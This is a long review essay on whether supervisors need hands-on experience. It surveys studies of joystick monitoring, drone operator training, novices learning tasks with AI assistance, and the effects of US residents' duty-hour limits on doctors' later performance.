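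The experiment lasted six days, and two of the three groups switched roles halfway through. The first day of each half was for training.

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering first | Steered | Monitored |
| Monitoring first | Monitored | Steered |
| Monitoring only | Monitored | Monitored |

Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed in one score. They measured accuracy from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, multiplied it by ten, and subtracted the average reaction time in seconds. A student who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and instant, perfect detection would score 10. In the first half, the students who steered scored much higher than those who monitored (F(1,10) = 18.4, p < 0.001). The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a value this large would rarely arise by chance. The students who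 steered were both faster (F(1,10) = 13.66, p < 0.01) and more accurate.

This first result shows only that people notice faults more easily while they are at the controls. The second half is more relevant to the worry about junior work, because some of the monitors had steered before. These students did better than those who had only monitored (F(1,10) = 5.19, p < 0.05). Familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain the difference, since the monitoring-only group had spent just as long there, and its first three days brought no measurable benefit in the next three.

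Monitoring did little to prepare students for steering, either. Those who switched to the joystick detected changes better on their first day than students who had begun with it, but the lead was gone by the second day, and the overall difference was not significant. Past steering also did not fully replace current steering, since in the second half the students who were now steering still did better than the monitors who had steered earlier (F(1,10) = 6.76, p < 0.05).

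With six students in each group, the true benefit of earlier steering could easily be much smaller or larger than the measured one. The result also fits poorly with an earlier study by the same researchers, Wickens and Kessel's *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection* (1977), in which five students both steered and monitored. Those five monitored almost identically to the later students who had never steered, though they should have done better if steering improves monitoring. Five people are too few to overturn the later result, but that result alone is too weak to support a theory of professional training.

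### Knowing how the system should behave

Wickens and Kessel explain their results with what they call an internal model, a person's expectation of how a system will respond. To notice a fault, people need both this expectation and information about what the system is doing now. A more precise expectation lets them detect smaller departures from it.

Someone steering the cursor knows what command they just gave and can compare it with how the cursor moves. A monitor who sees the cursor drift can't easily tell whether the autopilot or a disturbance moved it. The person steering can also test a suspicion by moving the stick, and may feel their hand working differently after a change.

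Monitors have the advantage of having less to do, and a fault may be easier for them to see. A skilled person at the controls may correct for a fault so well that the cursor stays on target and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Bainbridge worried that autopilots could hide a failing engine in a similar way. People can also adapt their internal model to a faulty system and, after enough time, start to treat its behaviour as normal, so a fault that they don't notice early may become harder to notice later.

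Kessel and Wickens first attributed much of the advantage to the feel of the joystick. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of such research for MITRE, reports that they then tested this idea by removing the stick's resistance and were surprised to find that people detected changes just as well. The feel of steering also can't directly explain why former steerers made better monitors, since they were no longer steering. In the journal version of the experiment, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Kessel and Wickens concluded that monitors who had steered relied on different perceptual cues from those who hadn't. Steering may have taught them what to look for, as years of working on contracts taught the partner to check the definition of "assignment."

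### When monitors did better

Ephrath and Curry found almost the opposite in 1977. According to Gawron, they had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither, and an autopilot handled the rest. In some landings, the researchers introduced a fault in one direction of movement. Pilots took longer to notice a fault in a direction they were controlling themselves. They also missed some of those faults, but none in a direction the autopilot was handling.

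The pilots had a much harder job than students following a target on a screen, especially when the simulator added gusts of up to 30 knots. Ephrath attributed much of the difference to the extra work of steering. Wickens and Kessel also point out that Ephrath's faults pushed the aircraft off its path, while the faults in their own study changed how the system responded to steering. Anyone watching the instruments can see an aircraft leave its path, but a person may need to be steering to notice a change in response.

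William Rouse suggested in 1981 that steering helps when it provides useful clues to a fault and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. Gawron finds this explanation plausible but describes the research as sparse and contradictory. In a later study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task themselves, and fewer than 40% when they monitored an automated version. They also had tracking and fuel tasks to do, so a heavy workload does not always favour monitoring.

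The conflict matters less for training supervisors than it first appears, because Ephrath and Curry compared steering with monitoring at the moment of the fault, in pilots who already knew how to fly. The study doesn't show how someone who had never flown would have done. Earlier flying may be part of why the pilots monitored so well, which would fit with the second half of Kessel and Wickens' experiment.

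But experience doesn't make every fault easy to see. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 faults where the autopilot stopped responding, but 5 of 216 where it slowly steered off course. An autopilot that stops responding gives a monitor less to notice, as does an AI that leaves something out.

### From a joystick to a contract

Unlike the joystick experiment, checking a legal memo doesn't involve tracking movement or reacting within seconds. The value of knowing what to expect is most likely to carry over. An experienced programmer, for example, may know enough to suspect a bug fix that merely adds a delay.

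But reviewers of documents can often see more than the students who monitored. Those students saw the cursor move without knowing what commands the autopilot had given. The partner can compare the AI's table with the contracts line by line. A programmer can also run the code with different inputs, which is rather like being allowed to move the joystick. Both can get some of the advantages of doing the work while they review it, if they take the time.

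The experiment also gives weak support to the claim that supervisors need years of junior work, because the students gained their advantage from three days of steering. Contract law takes far longer to learn than steering with a joystick, but the result is consistent with a short period of hands-on practice being enough. A firm could provide that practice for much less money than a traditional apprenticeship.

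The monitoring-only group's results are less encouraging for people who expect juniors to learn by checking AI output. These students practised detecting faults for days, with feedback after every trial, but the practice apparently helped them little later. However, the feedback covered only how well they had done. A partner who explains why an associate missed a clause gives the associate much more to learn from.

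One study in Gawron's review is closer to office work. In 2000, Kerstholt and Passenier had 30 maritime students diagnose simulated faults with a computer's help. Some students had to enter readings from the affected systems before the computer gave its advice, while others received a diagnosis automatically. The advice was the same, but students with the automatic version took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered readings also worked through problems more methodically. This suggests that reviewers may benefit from doing some of the reasoning, even if they don't do the whole task by hand.

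A closer test for law would copy the three-group design. Some beginners would review contracts by hand for several months while others corrected an AI's tables, and then everyone would check new tables with planted errors. The patent-lawyer trial compared juniors with seniors, who differ in much more than the number of drafts they have written. Assigning beginners to the groups at random would remove that problem.

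### Why only some drones had pilots

Operating a drone can be largely supervision. On the US Navy's Pioneer, for example, the operator inside the control station typically monitored an autopilot, according to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications* (Weeks, 2000). The Navy, Marine Corps and Army let specially trained enlisted personnel do this job without experience of crewed aircraft. But the Air Force required operators of its Predator drone to be military pilots, or navigators who had a commercial pilot's licence and were qualified to fly by instruments.

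Operators of the Predator drone had to be licensed pilots because of American aviation rules, not because anyone had shown that pilots were better at the job. The rules treated drones as aircraft, so their operators needed the right licence for the airspace. The Pioneer and the Army's Hunter flew fairly low and close to their operators, in restricted areas where no licence was needed. The Predator flew higher and farther away, in airspace that required one. Weeks, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recommended finding out which skills operators actually needed.

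In 2002, Schreiber and colleagues at the same laboratory tested the value of flying experience. According to McCarley and Wickens's *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, the study compared seven groups in a Predator simulator. Four were military: experienced Predator pilots, Air Force pilots about to join them, and recent graduates of two military flying courses. Two groups had just finished civilian flying courses, and the last were officer cadets with no flying experience. Everyone practised manoeuvres and landings until they reached a set standard, then flew 30 reconnaissance missions.

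The Predator pilots needed the fewest attempts to reach the standard, and the cadets needed the most. Even after everyone had reached that standard, the cadets kept the drone's camera on its target for less time than any of the four military groups. Flying experience may therefore have taught skills that the simulator's basic exercises did not.

Selection could also explain the result, since military pilots have to pass demanding tests before they train. Although the two groups with civilian training knew how to fly, McCarley and Wickens report no clear advantage for them over the cadets in reconnaissance. The participants were also flying the drone and pointing its camera themselves, which is less like checking an AI's work than monitoring an autopilot would be.

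### Noticing a fault and acting on it

An experiment at the Federal Aviation Administration tested something closer to monitoring. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (2012), Williams had 16 pilots and 16 people with no flying experience supervise a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Half of each group let the drone follow its route automatically, and the other half entered changes of direction and height themselves. During the flight, the engine sometimes failed or the drone drifted off its heading. Once the drone was ten degrees off, the heading on the screen turned red, and half of the participants also heard an alarm.

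Three of the eight pilots who had no sound responded to the drift before the warning appeared. None of the 16 non-pilots did, but neither did any of the eight pilots with an alarm, perhaps because they were waiting for it. Pilots and non-pilots did about equally well at responding to engine failures, spotting nearby aircraft and judging where they were.

Some people in both groups had noticed the drift early. Williams saw them move the cursor over the recovery button and wait for the warning before pressing it. Among those who entered their own directions, several non-pilots also let the drone stray from its route without correcting it, while every pilot made corrections. Williams doubts that only the pilots had noticed. Experience may have made the pilots more willing to act on what they saw, which a supervisor also has to do.

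Williams couldn't tell whether training or personality caused these differences. People who choose to become pilots may already be more inclined to take control. The pilots' experience also ranged from 73 to 3,000 hours. Only eight pilots were in the group without sound, so the three early responses are weak evidence.

### Accidents and later training

Drone accident records don't clearly favour pilots. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, cite research showing that the Predator had significantly more accidents involving human error than the Army's Shadow, whose enlisted operators had no flying background. They suggest that pilots' habits may hinder them, because pilots learn to use an aircraft's sound and movement, which a drone operator on the ground can't sense. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005)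 reports an Air Force study which also found that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators without flight training.

But the Predator and the Shadow were different aircraft with different controls and missions. The Predator's operators used a stick and rudder, which gave them more opportunities to make manual errors. These differences make accident records a weak basis for comparing the two groups of operators.

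Comparing accidents in a single aircraft over time avoids some of this problem. FlightGlobal reports that mechanical faults caused 12 of 15 Predator accidents from 1997 to 2003, while human factors caused 12 of the 15 crashes with more than $1 million in damage from 2004 to 2006. Pilots were also arriving with less experience. Fox News' *Human Error Behind Most Predator Crashes* reports that they had once typically completed two, three or more tours in a warplane, but the average had fallen to one. This drop in experience may not explain the shift, because the share of accidents due to people can rise simply when the machines become more reliable, and the overall accident rate had fallen from more than 40 per 100,000 flight hours to 32.

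The Shadow's record suggests that continued practice may matter too. Its fleet's annual flight hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Over that period, the rate of mid-level accidents nearly doubled. Human error accounted for 40% of all the fleet's accidents in the last three years, up from 17% in the three years before. Less practice is a plausible cause, but the figures can't rule out others, such as changes in crews, maintenance or missions.

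A shortage of pilots led the Air Force's chief of staff to order a trial in 2008 to see whether people without pilot training could learn to fly drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*. The service then created a separate course for them, with entry requirements based on those for ordinary pilots. One squadron found that trainees from this course needed more check rides, or flights with an examiner, than those who had trained as pilots, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014). An officer at the base called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation" for the job. The extra check rides show that the drone-course trainees learned more slowly, but not that they could never do the job well. The similar entry requirements make the comparison fairer, but trainees on the drone course had often volunteered for it, while the Air Force had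 reassigned others who had trained to fly crewed aircraft.

How much flying experience helps probably depends on the controls. McCarley and Wickens describe an Army study in which operators of the Hunter drone, who directed it by turning knobs, rated most flying skills as unimportant to their work. Pagan and colleagues compared Navy lists of the skills and traits important for drone operators and for pilots. Of the 42 on the operators' list, 38 were also important for pilots, and most of those were general, such as dependability and decision-making. The pilots' list also included manual skills, such as hand-eye coordination, that were missing from the operators' list.

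Experience with the drone itself may matter more. In *Comparing Three Variants of a Computational Process Model of Basic Aircraft Maneuvering*, Ball, Gluck and colleagues describe tests in which experienced drone pilots outperformed people who were highly experienced only in other aircraft. Experts know, for instance, which nose angle and engine speed will hold the Predator drone level at 67 knots. Novices rely on speed and height readings that lag behind the controls, so they tend to overshoot, as Bainbridge's beginners did.

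Even if flying experience helps, it may not be the cheapest way to get a good drone operator. Pagan and colleagues put the cost of training a military pilot at about $1 million, before any training on a particular drone, and the cost of training an operator of the Shadow drone at about $347,000. The military could spend the difference on a great deal of extra drone practice for each operator.

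## Do novices who work with AI keep the skill when it is removed?

In several experiments, people who had practised a task with AI did worse without it than people who had practised alone. In others, they did better and still had the advantage a day or a week later. Practising with AI seems most likely to harm learning when the AI does the part of the work that would have taught people something, and most likely to help when it shows them a good example or explains what they would have struggled to learn alone. No experiment has yet followed beginners in a real job for months and then tested whether they catch an AI's mistakes.

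### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two short tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other code ran. Half could ask a GPT-4o chatbot, which could write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

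Riva and colleagues found that the AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary that allows comparison between different tests. It was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned by running into errors and fixing them. Programmers without AI typically hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand the concept involved before their program would run. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison between question types in advance or randomly assign who would meet more errors.

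Most of these programmers were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore tests how people learn a new tool, not how they learn to program. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no particular reason to remember Trio afterwards. A junior programmer who will use a tool every day has more reason to learn it, but is often under the same pressure to hurry.

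### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested simpler skills on many more people. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments and analysed results from 1,058. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI every solution beforehand, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

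The people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anyone can solve three with an AI that has the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group than in the other group.

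The second experiment used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank, with the AI group at 71% and the others at 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%.

Adults don't forget how fractions work in fifteen minutes, so the AI users may have stopped trying as hard, especially since correct answers earned them nothing extra. Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether people would have recovered by the next day.

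In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked first without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without it, and finally without it again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for AI help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

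All three groups improved. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32. This is the order you would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI is significant only on a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final phase the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

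According to Riva and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues had already tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 earned practice grades 48% higher than students without it, but scored 17% lower on an exam after losing access. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this shortfall.

### Cover letters, new topics and customer support

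*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone. In the first experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then rewrote a bad letter using an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some rewrote it alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. The letters of people who had practised with the tool were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, although the tool users had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. A day later, the difference was 0.41 standard deviations.

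They seem to have learned from seeing a good letter. In another experiment, people who only read a letter that the AI had rewritten did as well on the final test as people who had practised with the tool, and both groups did better than people who had practised alone.

The scoring probably overstates the benefit an employer would see. An AI model marked each letter on how well it followed the same five principles the tool had demonstrated. The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of letters and say which applicant they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

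In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, and the others could use none. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored almost 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. In a second session about a week later, they scored 5 points higher on a new test. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations. The essays they wrote without AI in that session were also clearer and more relevant, though not significantly better overall.

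Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the gain in the first result, since students with access to AI were about 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. The experiment also kept all students in the room. Those with AI spent about as long on the topic as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading. At home, a student who finishes an essay early can stop working. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI will raise learning overall.

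*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes a study the two did with Lindsey Raymond at a company that gave about 1,300 of its customer-support agents an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents who had it resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced or least productive improved by up to 35%. During occasional unexpected outages, agents who had been using it still outperformed agents who had never had it. They kept only part of their gains, as Riva and colleagues note, but they had apparently learned some of the answers.

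Law students may benefit too. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which students who used AI early in a legal task did better later without it, which surprised the researchers. Schwarcz thinks legal training helps because it teaches people to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers.

Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants with no technical background do data-science tasks, but the consultants could no longer do them once the AI was removed.

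This table shows the results measured in standard deviations. All of them are for how well people did after losing access to AI. A minus sign means that people who had practised with AI did worse than those who had practised without it.

| Experiment | Task | Difference | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming tool | −0.74 | Straight after |
| Liu and colleagues, first | Fractions | −0.45 | Straight after |
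| Liu and colleagues, second | Fractions | −0.20 | Straight after |
| Liu and colleagues, third | Reading | −0.42 | Straight after |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | −0.19 | Exam after practice |
| Lira and colleagues, first | Cover letters | +0.38 | Straight after |
| | | +0.41 | One day |
| Contractor and Reyes | Unfamiliar topic | +0.27 | Straight after |
| | | +0.27 | About one week |

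### Learning less is not the same as losing a skill

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared AI practice with. Trattner proposes a framework for studying people who use AI to check whether claims are true, and it works for other skills too. It separates two quantities:

- The epistemic transfer effect is people's average score on a later test after practising with AI, minus the average after some other activity. The test uses new cases, and nobody has AI.
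- The tool-removal cost is people's average score with the AI switched on, minus their average without it, after the same practice.

Trattner gives an invented example in which people later judge new claims without AI. Those who practised with AI get 70% right, those who practised alone also get 70%, and those who did not practise get 60%. Having the AI available adds 20 points. The transfer effect of practising with AI is therefore zero compared with practising alone, and 10 points compared with not practising. Those who practised with AI do much better with the tool than without it, but they have learned as much as those who practised alone.

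Most of the losses in the table come from comparisons with people who practised alone, so they don't show that anyone lost a skill. Programmers who had never used Trio scored about 50% after learning it with AI, so they had probably learned something, though less than those who learned it without AI. Learning less is still a problem for a profession if people start supervising AI before they have caught up.

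Lira and colleagues also included a group that did not practise at all. A day later, people who had rewritten a letter alone did no better than this group, which helps explain why practising with AI looked so good by comparison. In the experiments that found losses, people who practised alone usually got good feedback. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after every wrong answer, Wu and colleagues revealed the solution to every puzzle, and the programmers could run their code and see it fail.

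If this explanation is right, the effect of AI on junior lawyers depends on how good their training was before. Associates who get detailed comments from a partner on their drafts could lose a lot by letting AI write them, while those who get no feedback might learn more from reading a good AI draft than from writing their own.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

A popular explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things but not when they ask it to do the work. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them into six groups by how they used it. The three groups that relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz. The other three, which asked about concepts or asked the AI to explain the code it had written, averaged 65% to 86%. Those scores were about the same as or better than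 those of the programmers without AI.

But these patterns are only observational, because the experiment randomly assigned who had AI, not how they used it. Each group also had only two to seven people. The lowest-scoring group repeatedly asked the AI to find their mistakes or check their code. This may have stopped them from learning, or they may have asked so often because they already understood less than the others.

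The second fractions experiment has the same problem. Among people with AI, those who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they used it for hints solved 76%, close to the 77% solved by people who never had it. The hints may not explain this difference, because the 37 people who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the group without AI, so they should have scored about the same. Their higher score suggests that people who chose to use AI less were better at fractions or more motivated, even though a short test beforehand had found no significant differences between the groups.

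Contractor and Reyes used students' chat logs to separate those who worked with the AI from those who had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays while they had access, but the improvement was gone a week later. Students who worked with it kept a gain of 0.29 standard deviations on the knowledge test, compared with 0.19 for the others. Neither gain by itself was clearly different from zero. The students had also again chosen how to use AI.

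The experiment by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence because the researchers assigned each student a version of the AI. The version that gave hints did much less harm than the one that gave solutions. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average, but losses often came from experiments where AI could do the practice for the learner. Several of the gains came from AI that researchers had designed to teach, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when a firm gives its juniors an ordinary chatbot.

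People can sometimes learn a lot from a finished answer, as they do with cover letters. A reader can see what makes a well-written letter good, especially after a lesson on what to look for. But being told that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 doesn't show anyone how to subtract fractions. Lira and colleagues make a similar point and doubt that their result extends to mathematics or programming. Contracts probably fall in between. An associate can see from a good AI draft how a termination clause should read, but not which alternatives the AI rejected or why an unusual clause would be dangerous in a particular deal.

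Trying a problem before asking for help might also protect learning. In the logic-puzzle study, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests they made was unrelated to their improvement. An extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy in the final phase. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since people chose when to ask.

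Trattner describes a more direct test, in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw the AI's verdict immediately, while others had to look at the evidence and commit to an answer first. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged new claims without the AI. Those who had answered first did no better and, if anything, slightly worse (odds ratio for a correct judgment 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The two groups' practice also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that trying first is useless. But firms that plan to protect their juniors' skills by making them attempt everything before they open the AI have fairly thin evidence that this works.

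### Does waiting longer change the result?

All the losses in the programming, fractions and reading experiments were measured straight after people used AI. The two experiments that also tested people a day or a week later, by Lira and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes, found gains. The delay can't explain these gains, because both experiments found gains on their immediate tests too, and these hardly changed with time. The difference in timing therefore doesn't show that the losses were only a brief shock from losing the tool.

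A delay could still change how serious the losses are. People who gave up on fractions because they missed the AI might be back to normal the next morning, but programmers who never understood how Trio works would still not understand it. Their disadvantage could even grow, because practice that feels easy can help people do well at the time without helping them remember.

Other evidence on longer periods is also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which people who had learned with AI were better at modifying code a week later. Liu and colleagues cite one by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had lasting losses.

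A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues follows people for much longer. According to Trattner, it uses 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed when the students started using AI. But Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got unusually high marks on it, as you would expect if AI was doing it for them.

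### Remembering an answer or finding an error

Customer-support agents see many of the same problems repeatedly. If the AI suggests a good reply to a common billing question, an agent can remember it when the AI is unavailable. A new lawyer can pick up standard clauses in the same way. This learning is useful, but it doesn't require the agent to recognise a bad suggestion about a problem they have never seen.

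Most of the other gains also come from tests in which people produced work or recalled facts. Lira and colleagues asked people to write another cover letter using the same five principles. Contractor and Reyes used new questions and essay prompts, but on the same topic. These tests show that people could use what they had learned, but not that they could find what was wrong with a polished piece of work.

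The few studies that test something closer to finding errors are less encouraging. In the programming experiment, the gap was largest on debugging. The patent-lawyer trial described earlier found no average benefit for juniors when they later marked up drafts without AI. This is not evidence that AI made them worse, but the improvement in their own drafts did not carry over to finding faults.

Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people discussed possible misinformation with an AI. They judged claims more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom could also explain the fall.

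These studies don't prove that people who work with AI learn to produce work but not to check it. They differ in too many other ways, and the programming experiment compared results by question type for only 52 people. But a firm that tests its juniors by having them write something without AI could easily miss poor checking, the weakness that matters most for supervision.

### The experiment nobody has run

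Nobody has run the contract-review experiment proposed earlier, in which some beginners work by hand for months, others use AI, and both groups then check for planted errors. To test the worry about junior work directly, the experiment would have to take place in people's first jobs, have the same seniors review both groups' work, and include omissions among the planted errors. The patent trial came closest, but it did not test whether people could catch an AI's mistakes. Neither did the customer-support study, which covered months of real work. The colonoscopy studies mostly followed doctors who already had the skill.

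Under Trattner's framework, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equally good. They should also switch the AI on and off at random when they measure how much people depend on it. In one test in the study of health claims, everyone had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four. They did much better on the first four, but tiredness could have caused some of the difference.

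A new study would also need current tools. In the programming experiment, participants had to read a chatbot's suggestions and put them into their own files. AI agents now write, run and correct code with little help. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further, because they leave less for the person to do. That seems likely for someone who never looks at the result. But a beginner who uses the saved time to study the agent's code might learn more than one who hunts for a typing mistake all afternoon.

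The hardest part may be finding beginners who will work without AI. In two early pilots for the programming experiment, about a quarter to a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the instructions stricter. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens for about an hour. A law firm could hardly record its associates' screens for a year, and few would want to be in the slower group without AI. It might be easier to let everyone use AI and randomly vary how many contracts each associate first has to review by hand.

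## What happened when doctors in training worked fewer hours?

After the United States cut trainee doctors' working week to 80 hours, doctors who trained under the new limit went on to treat patients who were no more likely to die, as far as researchers can tell. Newly trained surgeons became slightly slower relative to experienced ones, and some studies found that trainees performed fewer operations. The reform is one of the largest tests of what happens when beginners practise less, but it trimmed their practice without removing any kind of task, whereas AI could remove some kinds altogether.

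### From 100-hour weeks to 80

After medical school, American doctors spend three or more years as residents, treating hospital patients under supervision. In the 1980s residents sometimes worked more than 100 hours a week, and many doctors thought those hours were necessary for learning to practise alone. *Impact of work hour restrictions on the operative experience* (Ashraf, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) traces the limits on residents' hours to the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old patient, in New York in 1984, which drew attention to how long residents worked. New York State capped their week at 80 hours in 1989.

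The rest of the country followed in 2003, when the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets the rules for residency programmes, limited residents to 80 hours a week. It also limited shifts to 24 hours, plus up to six more for duties such as handing over patients. In 2011 the council cut the limit for first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours, but in 2017 it let them work 24 again, plus up to four more for handovers. Its chief executive, Nasca (2017), wrote that the shorter shifts had not brought the expected benefits and had disrupted first-year residents' training. The 80-hour weekly limit stayed in place throughout.

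Residents got substantially less practice. Philibert reports in *What Is Known*, a review of research on residents' hours, that internal medicine residents' weekly hours fell from more than 85 when the cap began to about 65, or by roughly a quarter. By one estimate, surgical trainees lost six months to a year of clinical training, or a tenth to a fifth of a five-year residency.

In an essay reprinted by BusinessDay, Anupam Jena, a doctor and professor of health care policy at Harvard, calls the 2003 reform arguably the "largest natural experiment in the history of modern medical training." In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances and allows a fair comparison. Residents could hardly choose whether to train before or after 2003, whereas Beane's successful surgical trainees may have been more talented or determined to begin with. Once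 the residents were in practice, researchers could look up what happened to their patients.

Almost every programme cut its hours at the same time. No group of new doctors trained on the old hours during the same years, so researchers had to find another comparison.

### New internists and their patients

In *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs*, Jena, Farid and colleagues (2019) compared doctors in their first year after residency with doctors in their tenth. All were general internists, who treat adults without operating. The study covered 485,685 hospital admissions between 2000 and 2012 of patients aged 65 or over on Medicare, the government insurance programme. The tenth-year doctors had all trained before the cap, so changes in their results would reflect other things, such as better treatments.

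Among patients of first-year internists, 10.6% died within 30 days in 2000–06 and 9.6% in 2007–12. Deaths among tenth-year internists' patients also fell, from 11.2% to 10.6%, so the first drop alone doesn't show that shorter hours produce better doctors. After adjustment, the death rate for the new doctors' patients improved by 0.1 percentage points more than the rate for the senior doctors' patients, a difference easily explained by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 points better to 0.6 points worse.

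Readmissions and spending did not differ significantly either. According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers also found no effect on deaths among the sickest patients, for whom a small mistake could be fatal. The results were the same for internists in their second year of practice.

The study can't rule out a small but important harm. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, training with shorter hours would cause six more deaths per thousand patients. The two groups' training also partly overlapped, because the "before" group includes doctors who finished residency in 2004 or 2005, after a year or two under the cap, and presumably some who had trained under New York's earlier limit.

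An earlier study by Jena and two colleagues used data on more than 4 million patients in Florida and found no harm from the reform. Harvard Medical School reported that among the quarter of patients at highest risk, 7.7% of those whose doctors had trained before the reform died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of those whose doctors had trained entirely under it. Residents who sleep more may learn more from each hour of training, but the national study in 2019 found no such benefit for the sickest patients. Jena acknowledged that hospital deaths are a very crude measure of a doctor's quality.

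### New surgeons and their experienced colleagues

Neither of Jena's studies covered surgeons, who need manual skill as well as medical knowledge. *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons* (Kelz, Niknam and colleagues, 2020) did. It began with 1,483,074 Medicare patients who had general or orthopaedic operations in 1999–2003 or 2009–2013. It counted surgeons as new for their first three years of independent work. The surgeons included 2,762 new ones who had trained before the reform, 2,119 new ones who had trained after it, and 15,041 with at least ten years in practice.

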